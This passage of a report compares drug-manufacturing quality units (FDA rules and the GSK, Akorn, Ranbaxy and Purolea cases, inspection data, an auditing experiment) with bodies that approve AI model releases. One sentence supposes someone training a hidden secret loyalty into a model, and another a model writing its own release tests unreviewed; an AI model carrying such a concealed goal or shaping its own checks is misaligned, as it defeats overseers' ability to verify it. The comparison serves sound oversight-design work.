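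FDA based this on ownership, but it makes the client's quality unit unusually independent of production. The people who made the batch work for a different company and can't promote, pay or dismiss the people who judge it. However, the client's unit has less direct access to the evidence. The contractor has the machines, the staff who saw what happened and the original records, so the client may learn about a jammed filling machine only if the contractor wrote it down.

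The client's quality unit also faces as much commercial pressure as any other. Its colleagues want to sell the batch, and they may have customers waiting and no other stock. All the texts discussed here aim for independence from production, but in ordinary commercial cases the pressure may come from the sales department or the chief executive. An AI developer that separated its release body only from the teams that train models would leave the same gap, because the person most eager to launch may work outside those teams.

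### Why the unit should not do production's work

The separation also means that quality units should not do the work of other departments. FDA gave this advice in 2006, but it goes back to a 1978 argument over the word "perform". Companies feared that the draft definition would have quality staff duplicating work that engineers did better. FDA agreed that the unit should not duplicate or take over that work. When another department has the expertise, the unit's job is to make sure that the company has used it.

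FDA gave examples of this division. A shipping department may choose the packaging specifications, and the quality unit then tests the packaging against them. Production staff may make minor adjustments to equipment without asking the unit each time, provided the unit has reviewed the adjustment procedure in advance.

FDA's stated reasons were expertise and management's freedom to organise the firm. Conflict of interest is another good reason, although FDA didn't give it in these replies. Suppose quality staff redesign the guard on a filling machine after a jam, and the next batch grows microbes. To reject the batch, they may have to conclude that their redesign caused the problem, so they have the same reason to look for another explanation that a production manager would have had. Production staff may also start to treat quality as somebody else's job.

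Quality staff are only partly separate from production. In its 2006 guidance, FDA described them as integrated into manufacturing activities and involved in investigating failures. If a filling machine fails, they need to understand it well enough to know when an explanation is wrong. But the more they help with the repair, the less independent their later judgement of it will be.

The unit also has no authority to tell production what to make. In the 1978 replies, FDA explained that "reject" means only that a material is not acceptable for its intended use as it stands. The company may then reprocess it, put it to another acceptable use, return it to the supplier or destroy it. The power to reject lets the unit rule options out, but not choose one and order production to carry it out. If production could make a drug by method A or method B and submits only batches made by A, the unit can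 refuse every batch, but it can't make one by B or order anyone else to.

A quality unit that can only reject products can do less damage if it is mistaken or corrupt, but it also can't force a company to fix a bad process. If the company would rather argue than fix the process, the unit can only keep rejecting the products, and it may face growing pressure to give in.

In practice, a unit can steer production to some extent by what it refuses, and more by refusing procedures than by refusing batches. A unit that preferred method B could reject every written procedure for method A until production gave up and drafted one for B. Production would still have to write that procedure and do the work, so it would have a chance to object if B was a bad idea.

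## How quality units have been overruled, corrupted and misled

A quality unit can have every power in section 211.22 and still fail. Managers can ignore or dismiss its staff, its own head can be dishonest, and other people can give it false records. The unit can also neglect its work. Each of these happened at one of four drug companies that ended up in court or received an FDA warning letter.

### Overruled: GSK at Cidra

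GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), a British drug company, owned a factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, through its subsidiary SB Pharmco. FDA sent the plant a warning letter in July 2002, and GSK sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality assurance manager, to help fix the problems. She reported further problems to her superiors. GSK dismissed her in 2003, and she sued in 2004 as a whistleblower under the False Claims Act.

In her complaint, quoted in JURIST's *GlaxoSmithKline settles health care fraud case for $3 billion* (2012), Eckard blamed "chronic, serious deficiencies in the quality assurance function at the Cidra plant". Fierce Pharma's *GSK to pay $750M over adulterated drugs* reports that she said GSK fired her instead of dealing with the problems she had warned it about. The article also mentions an allegation that the company sold 20 drugs of questionable safety from the plant.

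These claims never went to trial, and the company admitted to less than was alleged. In October 2010, SB Pharmco agreed to plead guilty to charges over adulterated drugs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Will Plead Guilty and Pay $750 Million to Resolve Manufacturing Deficiencies* (2010) lists four of them, all made between 2001 and 2005: Kytril (a sterile anti-nausea medicine), Bactroban (a skin antibiotic), Paxil CR (an antidepressant) and Avandamet (a diabetes drug). Of the $750 million, $150 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture, and $600 million settled civil claims.

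Adulterated drugs aren't necessarily defective, so the plea alone doesn't prove that patients received bad medicine. But *GSK Makes $750 Million Settlement Over Manufacturing Investigation* (FDAnews, 2010) reports that government investigators concluded the plant had mixed some drugs incorrectly, which made them ineffective, and had put drugs in the wrong bottles. The plea did not cover Eckard's dismissal, so the claim that GSK dismissed her because of her warnings still rests on her account.

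If that account is right, Eckard was independent in some important ways. She came from outside the plant, so Cidra's production managers probably had little control over her career, and she had seen the evidence herself. But she had no protection from dismissal, and she seems to have had no veto. The authority to reject batches belonged to the plant's own quality unit, which her complaint describes as part of the problem.

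GSK therefore overruled her only in the sense that managers ignored her warning. The charges did not depend on anyone shipping a batch that the quality unit had formally rejected. Such shipments may be rare because an inspector could easily prove them by finding the rejection in the records. A manager who wants to ship doubtful batches runs less risk by making sure nobody rejects them, either by replacing the people who might or by leaving a weak unit as it is.

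In March 2005, about two years after Eckard's dismissal, FDA seized stocks of Paxil CR and Avandamet. GSK closed the plant in 2009, saying that it did so for business reasons and had first worked hard to resolve the manufacturing problems. Eckard received about $96 million of the settlement, but she waited seven years without knowing whether she would get anything.

### Corrupted: Akorn

In August 2017, the head of quality at Akorn, an American maker of generic injections and eye drops, sent FDA a document containing fabricated data. Mark Silverberg had held the job for more than ten years. He was an executive vice president and reported directly to the chief executive, Raj Rai.

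*Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al* (Laster, 2018), a Delaware Court of Chancery opinion, describes Akorn's failing quality unit in unusual detail. The German company Fresenius agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn for $4.75 billion, including debt, but withdrew a year later, and Akorn sued to make it complete the purchase. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled for Fresenius after a five-day trial.

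The false data dated from before the takeover. Akorn was developing an eye treatment containing the antibiotic azithromycin at its plant in Somerset, New Jersey. The liquid was too thick for a required test for particles. In September 2012, a laboratory supervisor wrote results for the test in a notebook belonging to one of his chemists. Laster found no evidence that the supervisor had any data, and thought he had apparently made up the results. That December, Akorn included them in its application to sell the drug.

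Akorn assigned each laboratory notebook to one person. In autumn 2014, the chemist noticed entries in hers that were not in her handwriting. She told the supervisor, who did nothing. She then told a quality manager, who had all the scientists check their notebooks. They found numerous altered or missing entries, and two of the supervisor's own notebooks had disappeared. The supervisor resigned at the end of the year. The rules on records had exposed a forgery two years after it happened, but Akorn did not withdraw the application from FDA.

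Silverberg visited Somerset in July 2016 and interviewed the chemist, who identified entries for six more products that she hadn't written. He ordered staff to keep notebooks in the quality manager's office. The azithromycin data came up again in August 2017, when FDA asked about other stability tests in the application. Misbah Sherwani, the head of quality at Somerset, and a colleague concluded that Akorn had to withdraw the application.

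Silverberg told them to answer FDA's questions without asking for more time or opening an investigation. Sherwani asked him whether he was allowing the company to keep submitting inaccurate information, and she refused to sign the reply. He told her to stop emailing about it, and signed the reply on her behalf while she was out of the office. The false results went to FDA as an attachment.

Silverberg later said that the table of results wasn't attached when he signed, so he didn't know the reply would include it. Laster rejected this because Sherwani had made clear to Silverberg that signing would mean resubmitting the false data. Laster concluded that Silverberg wanted to avoid scrutiny until the takeover closed and the problem belonged to Fresenius. This was a civil case, so Laster only had to find that more likely than not, and Silverberg did not testify at the trial. The Delaware Supreme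 Court upheld the decision that December in a three-page order (Micheletti and Atkins, 2018, *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Akorn*).

Akorn's head of quality, Silverberg, had one of the five kinds of independence, a separate reporting line, which many quality managers lack. It didn't help, because Rai took little interest in what reached him through it. Rai chaired the company's quality oversight committee and received the company's internal audit reports, but he did not read them. In 2016, he and the board decided that Silverberg wasn't up to the job and should retire, but they kept him in it for almost two more years.

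Akorn had plenty of warnings. In January 2016, an employee at headquarters wrote in a staff survey that Silverberg had told his staff not to share information with the internal audit team and had misled regulators. The comment went to Rai and other senior managers, but nobody investigated it. Later that year, the consulting firm Cerulean visited Akorn's plant in Decatur, Illinois. It found that any employee could add, change or delete electronic data, and that Akorn had not switched on the feature that would have recorded who did so. Cerulean's consultant, who only worked with companies that had problems, testified that Akorn was among the three worst of the more than 120 drug companies he had assessed.

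Cerulean began a similar assessment at Somerset in January 2017 but couldn't finish it because Akorn's IT department didn't provide enough support. Cerulean's preliminary report warned that senior managers might face criminal liability under *Park*, the Supreme Court case on executives' responsibility for violations. According to Laster, the executives showed interest in Cerulean's work only by asking for that warning to be removed.

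After agreeing to the takeover, Akorn also replaced the regular internal audits planned at four sites for late 2017 with "verification" audits. These checked only whether staff had dealt with earlier findings, so they could not uncover new problems that might worry Fresenius. Akorn ended Cerulean's work and told its own IT staff not to spend time on data integrity, which means keeping records complete and protecting them from alteration. Silverberg had a data integrity plan drawn up for Decatur, but when the IT department objected, he assured them that the plan was meant to be shown to outside authorities and did not require them to do anything in the near term.

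Akorn could therefore show an inspector a quality department, an audit programme and a written plan. But a quality unit has its own evidence only if someone keeps looking for it, and Akorn had stopped looking. Sherwani had the evidence and refused to sign, but she had nobody to appeal to. She was refusing her own superior, and he could sign in her place. An EU Qualified Person has somewhat more protection, since only another Qualified Person can sign instead.

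The fraud surfaced because Fresenius received anonymous letters about Akorn. The first, in October 2017, alleged that Akorn was breaking the rules in developing its products, and a longer one in November added complaints about its quality controls. Fresenius had a contractual right of access to Akorn's records and staff before the purchase closed, so it hired specialist lawyers and data experts to investigate. Akorn had its takeover lawyers follow that investigation instead of starting its own. In December, while preparing employees for interviews, those lawyers learned about the azithromycin reply.

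Two days later, Silverberg asked Sherwani to agree on an explanation for why nobody had opened an investigation in August, and said he would get rid of the drafts. She immediately called one of the lawyers. Akorn withdrew the azithromycin application in March 2018, more than five years after first giving FDA the false data.

After a scandal in its quality department, Akorn moved Silverberg to an advisory post with a pay cut. It made his successor report to the head of pharmaceutical operations, a less independent reporting line than Silverberg's. Akorn estimated that fixing its data problems would take three years. At the trial in July 2018, it still had no plan because it was still working out what was wrong.

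### Misled: Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy was an Indian company that made generic drugs for the American market at two plants, Paonta Sahib and Dewas. In May 2013, its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. The subsidiary admitted making and distributing adulterated drugs, failing to file required reports with FDA, and making false statements to the agency (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*). Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million, made up of a $130 million fine, a $20 million forfeiture and $350 million for civil claims (The Pharma Letter, *US DoJ says Ranbaxy pleads guilty and agrees to pay $500 million*).

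The false statements concerned stability tests, in which a laboratory stores samples of a drug and tests them at intervals to see how long the drug lasts. Ranbaxy had run some of these tests weeks or months later than the dates it gave FDA. It had run others on the same day, or within a few days of each other, instead of months apart as required.

Suppose a drug loses 1% of its original strength each month, and its specification requires at least 95%. Tests run on schedule at three, six and nine months would give 97%, 94% and 91%, so the drug would fail at six months. If the laboratory instead runs all three tests in the third month and records them under the scheduled dates, every result will be 97%. Each measurement is accurate and meets the specification, so a reviewer who checks only the results will find nothing wrong. To discover the false dates, the reviewer would need the instrument's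 log or the record of when samples left storage.

Ranbaxy admitted misleading FDA, but it is less clear whether the false dates also deceived its own quality staff. Quality control staff often do this kind of testing, so some of them may have known about the dates or written them. The early history of Akorn's particle test is a clearer example of a misled quality unit, because for two years only the supervisor seems to have known that the results were false.

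Ranbaxy's managers had less excuse. The company acknowledged that consultants it had hired to audit the two plants told it about manufacturing violations in 2003 and again in 2005. Because the consultants worked for Ranbaxy, they could tell managers what was wrong but couldn't stop a shipment. Cerulean was in the same position at Akorn. Both companies had paid for evidence from outside their quality units, but neither had given anyone outside the company a way to act on it.

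Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy manager, contacted FDA in 2005 and later sued the company as a whistleblower. Eban's *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* (2013) reports that the court unsealed his lawsuit on the day Ranbaxy pleaded guilty. FDA inspectors who visited Dewas in 2006 and 2008 found incomplete testing records and an inadequate stability-testing programme, according to International Business Times' *Ranbaxy Laboratories Ltd agrees to pay $500 million*. The article also says that nobody had reported health problems from the drugs. This is only mildly reassuring, because a patient who doesn't recover on a weak antibiotic may never suspect the tablets.

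In early 2009, according to GaBI Online's *Ranbaxy pays US$500 million to resolve US litigation*, FDA stopped reviewing applications for drugs made at Paonta Sahib because it believed that Ranbaxy had falsified data. In January 2012, Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree that required it to create a separate Office of Data Reliability and to hire an outside expert to review the plants and audit the applications that relied on their data. Ranbaxy also had to withdraw any application found to contain untrue statements of material fact, and to pay for future outside audits of the plants.

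Ranbaxy already had quality staff, but the Office of Data Reliability had a different job. A quality unit reads records mainly to decide whether a product is good, and may assume the records are honest. The new office had to check whether the data were true. Since it was still part of Ranbaxy, the decree added outside auditors, and a federal judge could punish the company if it didn't cooperate. Together these measures provided the independent evidence and outside authority that the 2003 consultants had lacked.

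They did not end the trouble. Citeline's *Ranbaxy’s $500 Million Settlement Includes Criminal Penalties* reports that Ranbaxy still faced many regulatory and operational hurdles under the decree in 2013. In January 2014, FDA barred another Ranbaxy plant, at Toansa, from supplying ingredients for American drugs. Inspectors had found that staff there retested failed materials until they passed, and did not report or investigate the failures. This suggests that manipulating results to get a pass was common in the company, and that two years of court supervision had not stopped it. It doesn't prove that the new office had failed at its job, because the decree's rules on data were aimed mainly at drug applications.

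### Absent: Purolea

The rules let a quality unit rely on others' work as long as the unit reviews it. The unit at Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, skipped that review. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company as a maker of homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected the company in October 2025 and sent it a warning letter in April 2026.

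The company had used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. Manufacturing Chemist reports that the quality unit did not review or verify these documents before the company used them. FDA objected to the missing review but accepted that a company may use AI to help write documents. A lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) likewise thought the letter did not mean the agency was against AI.

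In the warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), FDA said that, besides the problems with the AI documents, the quality unit had failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release, that procedures existed and staff followed them, and that the company adequately controlled its manufacturing process. FDA also found the ingredient testing inadequate and warned that one possible contaminant, whose name it redacted from the public version, had caused fatal poisonings around the world.

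An unread specification can do more damage than an unread batch record. If nobody reads the record of one batch, the company may miss a mistake in that batch. But if an AI agent writes the specification for a cream and omits the test for a poisonous contaminant, and nobody reads it critically, a conscientious reviewer who checks every batch against the specification will still approve contaminated ones. A body that approves AI model releases could make the same mistake if it let a model write its tests and never asked whether they were the right ones.

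More independence probably wouldn't have helped. FDA's findings on the quality unit described work that nobody had done, and did not accuse production managers of pressuring the unit. A unit with a separate reporting line, secure jobs and its own laboratory would have failed too if its staff hadn't read the documents, or hadn't known enough to see what was missing from them.

No whistleblower seems to have been involved. FDA inspectors found the problem, and according to *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, the company itself told them it had used AI agents to help it comply with the rules. The company has since stopped making drugs, so there may never be a corrected quality unit to examine.

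### Where the alarm came from

In all of these cases, outsiders learned of the problem by some route other than a quality unit's decision to reject something, usually long after someone had first warned the company.

| Company | Earliest known warning to the company | How outsiders learned | Time until action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK | FDA's letter and Eckard's reports, 2002–2003 | FDA inspection, then Eckard's lawsuit | About 2 years from her dismissal to the seizure of drugs |
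| Akorn | The chemist's report, autumn 2014 | Anonymous letters to Fresenius, October 2017 | About 3½ years until Akorn withdrew the application |
| Ranbaxy | The consultants' audit, 2003 | A former manager's report to FDA, 2005, and FDA inspections | About 9 years until the consent decree |
| Purolea | None known before the inspection | FDA inspection, October 2025 | About 6 months until the warning letter |

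These four scandals show how a quality unit can fail, but not how often. They make quality units look unreliable at exposing serious wrongdoing, but much of that impression comes from how the cases were found. When a quality unit catches a falsified record and rejects the batch, the company has no reason to announce it. Suppose that quality units face 1,000 serious attempts to get bad products or false data past them, and that outsiders expose four of the attempts that succeed. The public will hear of four failures, all exposed from outside, whether the quality units stopped 990 of the attempts or only 500.

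At GSK, Akorn and Ranbaxy, someone working for the company found serious problems and reported them well before the authorities forced a correction, but had difficulty getting anyone with power to act. Staff at an AI release body would face the same difficulty if they could report their findings only to the executives who wanted to launch. That is a reason to let them report to someone else as well, such as a board member or a regulator, though Akorn's experience shows that a board member may not be enough. When Ron Johnson, an Akorn director who had once worked at FDA, complained to Silverberg in 2016 that the company kept tolerating violations, Silverberg suggested that they discuss it by phone.

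Outside scrutiny also has limits. FDA typically inspected Akorn's sites at least once a year, and in 2018 its inspectors listed problems at Decatur that earlier inspectors had recorded as far back as 2004. But FDA had the fabricated azithromycin results for five years and does not seem to have discovered that they were fabricated. Fresenius also missed the data problems, although it examined Akorn's documents and visited its plants before agreeing to the takeover. Fresenius's chief executive later explained that a company buying a competitor may not look at some areas, including product development. The outsiders made progress after an insider told them where to look.

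Johnson told his fellow directors that most data integrity problems surface when whistleblowers go to FDA. He had the experience to judge, although he could count only the problems that had surfaced. If he is right, exposure depends on how many people know about the wrongdoing and whether one of them objects. At Akorn and Ranbaxy, people falsified data to help sell drugs, so the deception was part of ordinary business and colleagues were likely to come across it. Someone who trains a secret loyalty into a model would have more reason to hide it, and could hide it from nearly everyone.

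Akorn's laboratory supervisor, who appears to have acted alone, comes closest to that among these cases. His results went into an FDA application, and nobody at the company objected. The chemist discovered them two years later because he had written them in her notebook and the handwriting was not hers. She would not have noticed them if he had used one of his own notebooks.

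## How well the system works overall, and what it costs

The studies described here measure the effect of GMP as a whole, so they don't show how much of any benefit comes from the quality unit and how much from clean rooms, trained staff and validated machines. The best way to measure the quality unit's effect would be to compare drugs from factories that have one with drugs from similar factories that don't, but nobody can do this in the United States because the rules require every drug manufacturer to have one. A researcher could still compare units that report to the head of production with units that report to the chief executive, but none of these studies does so.

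### What inspectors find

In fiscal 2024, FDA inspectors cited drug companies 184 times because the quality unit's duties and procedures were not in writing or staff did not follow them. *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists this as the most common good manufacturing practice (GMP) finding that year. *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*, a tally of FDA data by the trade website GMP Insiders, counts 243 such citations in fiscal 2025.

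| Finding | Citations, fiscal 2024 | Citations, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality unit's procedures not written or not followed | 184 | 243 |
| Discrepancies or failures not properly investigated | 116 | 164 |
| Written production procedures missing or inadequate | 109 | 162 |
| Laboratory controls not scientifically sound | 109 | 121 |

Quality units may not have got worse. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 1,248 drug quality assurance inspections in fiscal 2025, up from 972 a year earlier. There were about 19 quality-unit citations per 100 such inspections in both years, though this ratio is rough because some citations come from other kinds of inspection. The law firm Reed Smith gives a broader count of about 1,900 drug inspections in each year, and on that count the citation became about a third more common. The citation data are also incomplete. FDA's *Inspection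 Observations* notes that its spreadsheets leave out forms that inspectors prepare by hand.

Warning letters are an even poorer guide to trends. Reed Smith counted 249 letters about drugs in fiscal 2025, up from 167, but attributed most of the rise to a crackdown on deceptive advertising that began on 9 September. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA official* that only 35% of the letters from FDA's drug centre that year concerned GMP.

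None of these counts gives the share of factories that are failing, because FDA doesn't choose factories at random. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* explains that the law requires a schedule based on risk, including how dangerous the product is, past recalls and the factory's inspection record. In fiscal 2025, 18% of 1,309 inspections (61 of them by foreign regulators), or about 236, ended in the worst of FDA's three grades, "official action indicated". The inspections covered only some of the 5,953 manufacturing sites in FDA's catalogue.

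Assuming each of those inspections covered a different site, only 4% of all sites would deserve the worst grade if every site FDA skipped was fine, and about 18% would if its targeting were no better than chance. The true share could be even higher, since inspectors miss some problems.

The grades also don't measure how many bad drugs reach patients, since a breach of GMP doesn't mean that the batch was defective.

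### Inspections, recalls and side effects

American plants received the worst grade in 21.6% of inspections in fiscal 2025, and Chinese plants in 8.0%. One possible explanation is that the FDA has usually visited American plants with little or no notice, while plants in China and India have had weeks or months to prepare.

Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, described a study that he and his colleagues conducted of Indian plants that FDA had inspected with notice and later without notice in a pilot programme. The odds of the worst grade were nearly 250% higher in the unannounced inspections. If a plant had a 10% chance of the worst grade in an announced inspection, that increase in odds would raise the chance to about 28%.

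This was a working paper, and the lack of warning may not explain the whole increase. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, notes that FDA largely paused drug inspections in March 2020. Some plants may therefore have gone longer than usual without a visit and deteriorated. Emily Cuddy of Duke University and colleagues examined foreign inspections from 2012 to 2022 and found that compliance tended to fall as the time since the last inspection grew, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Under either explanation, the plants' quality units had not kept them in the state they reached when an inspector was due. FDA announced in May 2025 that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad.

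Inspection grades seem to carry some information about product quality. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, 2017) tested whether a poor inspection made a later recall more likely. They studied medical devices, which have their own manufacturing rules, and used a statistical model of how the risk of a recall changes over time. Their data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years, according to a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017).

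Inspection results reliably predicted recalls, but became unreliable when the same investigator kept returning to a plant. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the risk of a recall was 21% higher when an investigator came a second time, and 57% higher after a third visit. The researchers estimated that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 device recalls a year, a fall of 20%. This assumes familiarity caused the extra recalls, but FDA may have sent the same investigators back to plants it already considered troublesome. If familiarity does make an inspector who visits every year or two less vigilant, it could be a greater problem for quality staff, who see the same colleagues every day.

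Another study, by In Joon Noh, Ball and colleagues, compared harm to patients across 2,443 generic drugs. It matched drugs with the same active ingredient, form and route into the body, so that any difference between them should come from how the companies made them. ScienceAlert reported that drugs made in India had 54% more reports of serious adverse events, such as hospitalisation, disability or death, than equivalent drugs made in the United States. According to Ball, the difference was greatest for older drugs, which sell for less, giving their makers more reason to cut costs.

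Anyone can report an adverse event to FDA, and a report doesn't prove that the drug was at fault. Ball accepted that the data are imperfect but argued that random errors would have hidden a difference of this size, not created one. That is true of random errors, but these errors may not be random. If hospitals that treat sicker patients also buy more of the cheaper Indian drugs, those drugs will have more reports even if nothing is wrong with them. The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, an industry group, replied that FDA applies the same approval standards in both countries and that Indian plants face more scrutiny than others (Deccan Herald).

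Companies that sell drugs in the United States must have a quality unit wherever their factories are, so the Indian and American drugs came from plants with the same formal veto. If the difference between them is real, the legal requirement is not enough by itself to produce equal quality, which weakens the case for relying on quality units.

FDA also tests some products directly, with more reassuring results. It tested more than 160 cough, cold and allergy medicines for two industrial solvents that have killed children in several countries when manufacturers used them, illegally or by mistake, in place of a safe ingredient. None exceeded the safety limit. In tests of 189 aerosol products such as sunscreens, the highest level of benzene, which can cause cancer, was half the usual limit. But a small survey can't rule out a rare problem. Even if the 160 medicines were chosen at random, nearly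 2% of all such medicines could still exceed the limit.

These good results came from an industry that often skips the relevant check, which is testing the identity of ingredients. Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu (2025), in *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance*, reviewed 85 letters to drug manufacturers and found that 49 cited this failure. Most suppliers send the ingredient named on the label, so a company can skip the test for years without harming anyone. The omission becomes dangerous only when a supplier makes a mistake or cheats.

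All this evidence concerns ordinary failures, where companies cut corners or make mistakes often enough to affect averages. A single insider who tampered with one product and covered it up would barely change recall rates or adverse-event reports, so these measures can't show whether quality units would stop such a person.

### An experiment on who pays the checker

The strongest causal evidence comes from outside the drug industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test what would happen if the factory didn't choose or pay the auditor.

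The system already had formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. Even so, factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which at most plants would not have covered the cost of taking and analysing all the required readings, so some auditors were evidently inventing them.

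The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers put half the plants in each of two regions, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, in unannounced visits that usually came within a couple of weeks.
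- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers also had the same agencies repeat readings at some of the other plants. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the legal standard, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their character.

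Average pollution at plants under the new system also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think the plants expected the regulator to receive more accurate reports, and the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

A drug company also chooses and pays the people who judge its products, so the result is a reason to worry about bonuses and dismissals in quality units. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed, although they found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. A drug company has more reason to want honest results than a polluting factory does, because bad medicine can lead to recalls and lawsuits, while pollution mostly harms the factory's neighbours.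 The Gujarat auditors also only wrote reports, whereas a quality unit decides whether to release a batch.

The repeat readings may be the easiest part to copy, since drug companies already keep reserve samples that somebody else could test. They work well against a checker who lies, but would do less against a tamperer who had deceived an honest checker, because a second laboratory running the same test on the same sample will miss whatever the test wasn't designed to detect.

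### A rejection that worked

Companies rarely publicise the batches they reject, so the public record contains many more of the problems that quality units missed than of those they caught. For many drugs, companies must tell FDA within three working days about significant quality problems in products they have already distributed. They sent 4,059 initial alerts of this kind in fiscal 2025, about 13% of which concerned contamination or sterility.

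One rejection became public because the product was in demand worldwide. In early 2021, Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, was making the active substance for both Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccines at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. Each vaccine uses a different modified virus, and AstraZeneca's virus got into a batch meant for Johnson & Johnson. Johnson & Johnson rejected the batch, which could have made up to 15 million doses, before any of it went into vials.

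Emergent's own checks had missed the contamination, which Johnson & Johnson's laboratory in the Netherlands found while testing the batch. Having a client's quality unit judge a contractor's product worked here because the client had its own laboratory and did not depend on Emergent's account of the batch.

FDA inspected Bayview in April 2021 and found that Emergent had not investigated the contamination thoroughly enough to rule out other affected batches. A 2022 staff report from the US House of Representatives said that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine from the plant eventually went to waste, and that Emergent employees had removed quality hold tags from containers before an FDA visit in February 2021. The system kept a contaminated batch from patients, but at the last check before filling and at great expense. The contamination was also an accident, so nobody had designed it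 to get past Johnson & Johnson's test.

### Delay, staff and paperwork

Quality units delay drug releases even when nothing is wrong. A standard sterility test takes 14 days because the laboratory has to give any microbes time to grow, and reviewing the records may take longer. The wait usually costs little money. If a batch is worth $2 million and the company pays 8% interest, holding it for 30 days costs about $13,000. The delay matters more if patients need the drug now or if it will soon expire.

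Delays to new products can last much longer. The FDA analysed nearly 10,000 applications and supplements from fiscal 2024 and 2025 that required it to assess a factory. By May 2026, it had withheld approval from 12% of them because of concerns about the factory, and quality-unit failures were among the most common findings. More than half of the delays involved factories that already had the worst inspection grade or were at risk of it, so companies could have avoided many of these delays by using a different plant. The delays mostly result from having a poor quality unit, and a good one should reduce them.

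Staff are a continuing expense. If a quality unit costs $5 million a year at a plant that makes 50 million vials a year, it adds 10 cents to the cost of each vial. That is negligible for a $1,000 cancer drug but a serious expense for a vial that sells for a dollar. Ball argues that patients, pharmacists and insurers can't tell a well-made generic from a poor one, so they buy on price and reward the company that spends less on quality. He recommends printing a quality rating on the label. In an experiment he described to the Senate, pharmacists and consumers preferred a Chinese or Indian drug with five stars to an American one with three.

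The harm done when paperwork replaces judgement is harder to measure. An inspector can easily prove that a signature is missing but would struggle to prove that a reviewer had stopped thinking, so a cautious company will spend its money on signatures. The most common FDA finding concerns written procedures, and Akorn had a data integrity plan that its head of quality described as something to show outsiders. GMP Insiders concludes that companies' procedures often do not match what their staff do. Peter Baker, a former FDA investigator who now runs a consulting firm, told a conference that it was time to treat quality as a partner in the business instead of a roadblock. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but companies that see the unit only as a source of forms and delays are probably less likely to listen when it finds something serious.

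### When the product is scarce

In late 2022, FDA inspected a plant in Gujarat owned by the Indian company Intas. The inspectors reported severe failures in the quality unit's oversight. They found plastic bags full of torn and shredded records, some of them on a truck, and learned that an employee had poured acid over others. Intas stopped production. It had been supplying about half of the United States' cisplatin, a cheap generic chemotherapy drug that can cure some cancers.

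FDA declared a shortage of cisplatin in February 2023. Doctors turned to a related drug, carboplatin, which then ran short too. In a survey that spring by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, 70% of responding centres were short of cisplatin and 93% of carboplatin. FDA allowed a Chinese company, Qilu, to send cisplatin that the agency had never approved for the American market.

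This shortage happened because Intas's quality unit had failed to keep the plant in order and American buyers had come to depend on a single factory for half their supply, not because quality control was strict. But it shows why a product is so much harder to reject when nobody can replace it. Suppose a drug would save 100 lives in a group of 1,000 patients, and there is a 2% chance that a doubtful batch is inert. Rejecting that batch saves two more lives on average if a sound one is available elsewhere, but loses 98 if there is no other batch.

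Regulators also weigh quality problems against the risk of shortages. When FDA put Sun Pharma's plant at Halol, also in Gujarat, on an import alert in December 2022, it exempted 14 products because of that risk. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2025 that FDA had granted such exemptions to more than 150 drugs or their ingredients since 2013, all from factories it had otherwise banned. Each exemption may have been right for the patients who needed the drug that month, but manufacturers learn from them that a ban is less likely to apply in full if they make something hospitals can't do without. A release body would face the same difficulty if its company had only one new model ready and had already promised it to customers, although a company's need for a product to sell is a weaker reason for an exemption than a hospital's need for chemotherapy.

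FDA can sometimes exempt a drug from an import ban and require the company to run extra tests on each batch, with an outside expert overseeing them before release. This gives patients some protection while the company repairs its factory, but it relies heavily on testing samples.

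## Who can block a model release at AI developers today

None of the leading AI developers has publicly described a body with all the powers of a drug company's quality unit. They have written procedures for reviewing their most capable models before release, but in most of these, executives make the decision with advice from safety staff. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board has the closest thing to a veto, since it can halt a release.

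### OpenAI's advisers, executives and board committee

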